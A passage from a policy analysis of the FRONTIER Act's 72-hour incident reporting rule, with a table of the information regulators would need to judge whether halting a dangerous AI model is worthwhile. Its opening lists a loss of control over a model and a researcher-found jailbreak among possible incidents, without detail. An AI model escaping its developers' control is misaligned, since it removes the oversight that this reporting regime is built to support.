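Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include stolen weights, a loss of control over a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it, like Amazon's, would probably not qualify. An evaluator who judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

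The bill requires an incident report to include the date, the reason the incident is critical and whether it involved a model in internal use. The report doesn't have to include how many people use the model or how many copies exist, although regulators could add such requirements later. To estimate how much a halt could still achieve, regulators would need at least the following.

| Information | What it helps to estimate | Who holds it |
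|---|---|---|
| Steps that reproduce the flaw, and how often they work | How serious the danger is | The people who found it, and the developer |
| Results of the same test on rival models | T, or whether substitutes already exist | Government testing centres and independent evaluators, once they run the test |
| Daily use of the model itself, by country and type of account | Reach and growth | The developer, cloud companies and gateways, each for its own customers |
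| Records of suspicious requests | Whether misuse has begun | The developer, or the cloud company where the developer can't see customers' requests |
| Essential services that rely on the model, and their fallbacks | The cost of a halt | Those services and their software suppliers |
| Downloads, re-uploaded copies and derivatives | How much use would survive a halt | Hugging Face, ModelScope and companies that host the model |
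| Time needed to switch the model off or repair it | d, and whether a halt is necessary | The developer and every company that runs the model |

The steps that reproduce the flaw matter most, because without them nobody can test rival models for it or check a repair. Officials should ask for daily figures for the model itself, since a total for the whole product could be many times too high.

Some of this information will still be missing after three days. Download counts can't show how many people have a model, and a hospital may not know which model its software supplier uses. Regulators could instead calculate the preventable share for the shortest and longest plausible T. If a halt looks worthwhile in both cases, they don't need a better estimate before acting.

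Developers could prepare other parts of the answer before launch. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to register three contact people. It would also require every developer it covers to publish a report with each new model on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but the report wouldn't have to list the cloud companies, gateways and other businesses that offer the model. With that list and an emergency contact for each company, a regulator could start asking for usage figures within an hour of the first alarm.
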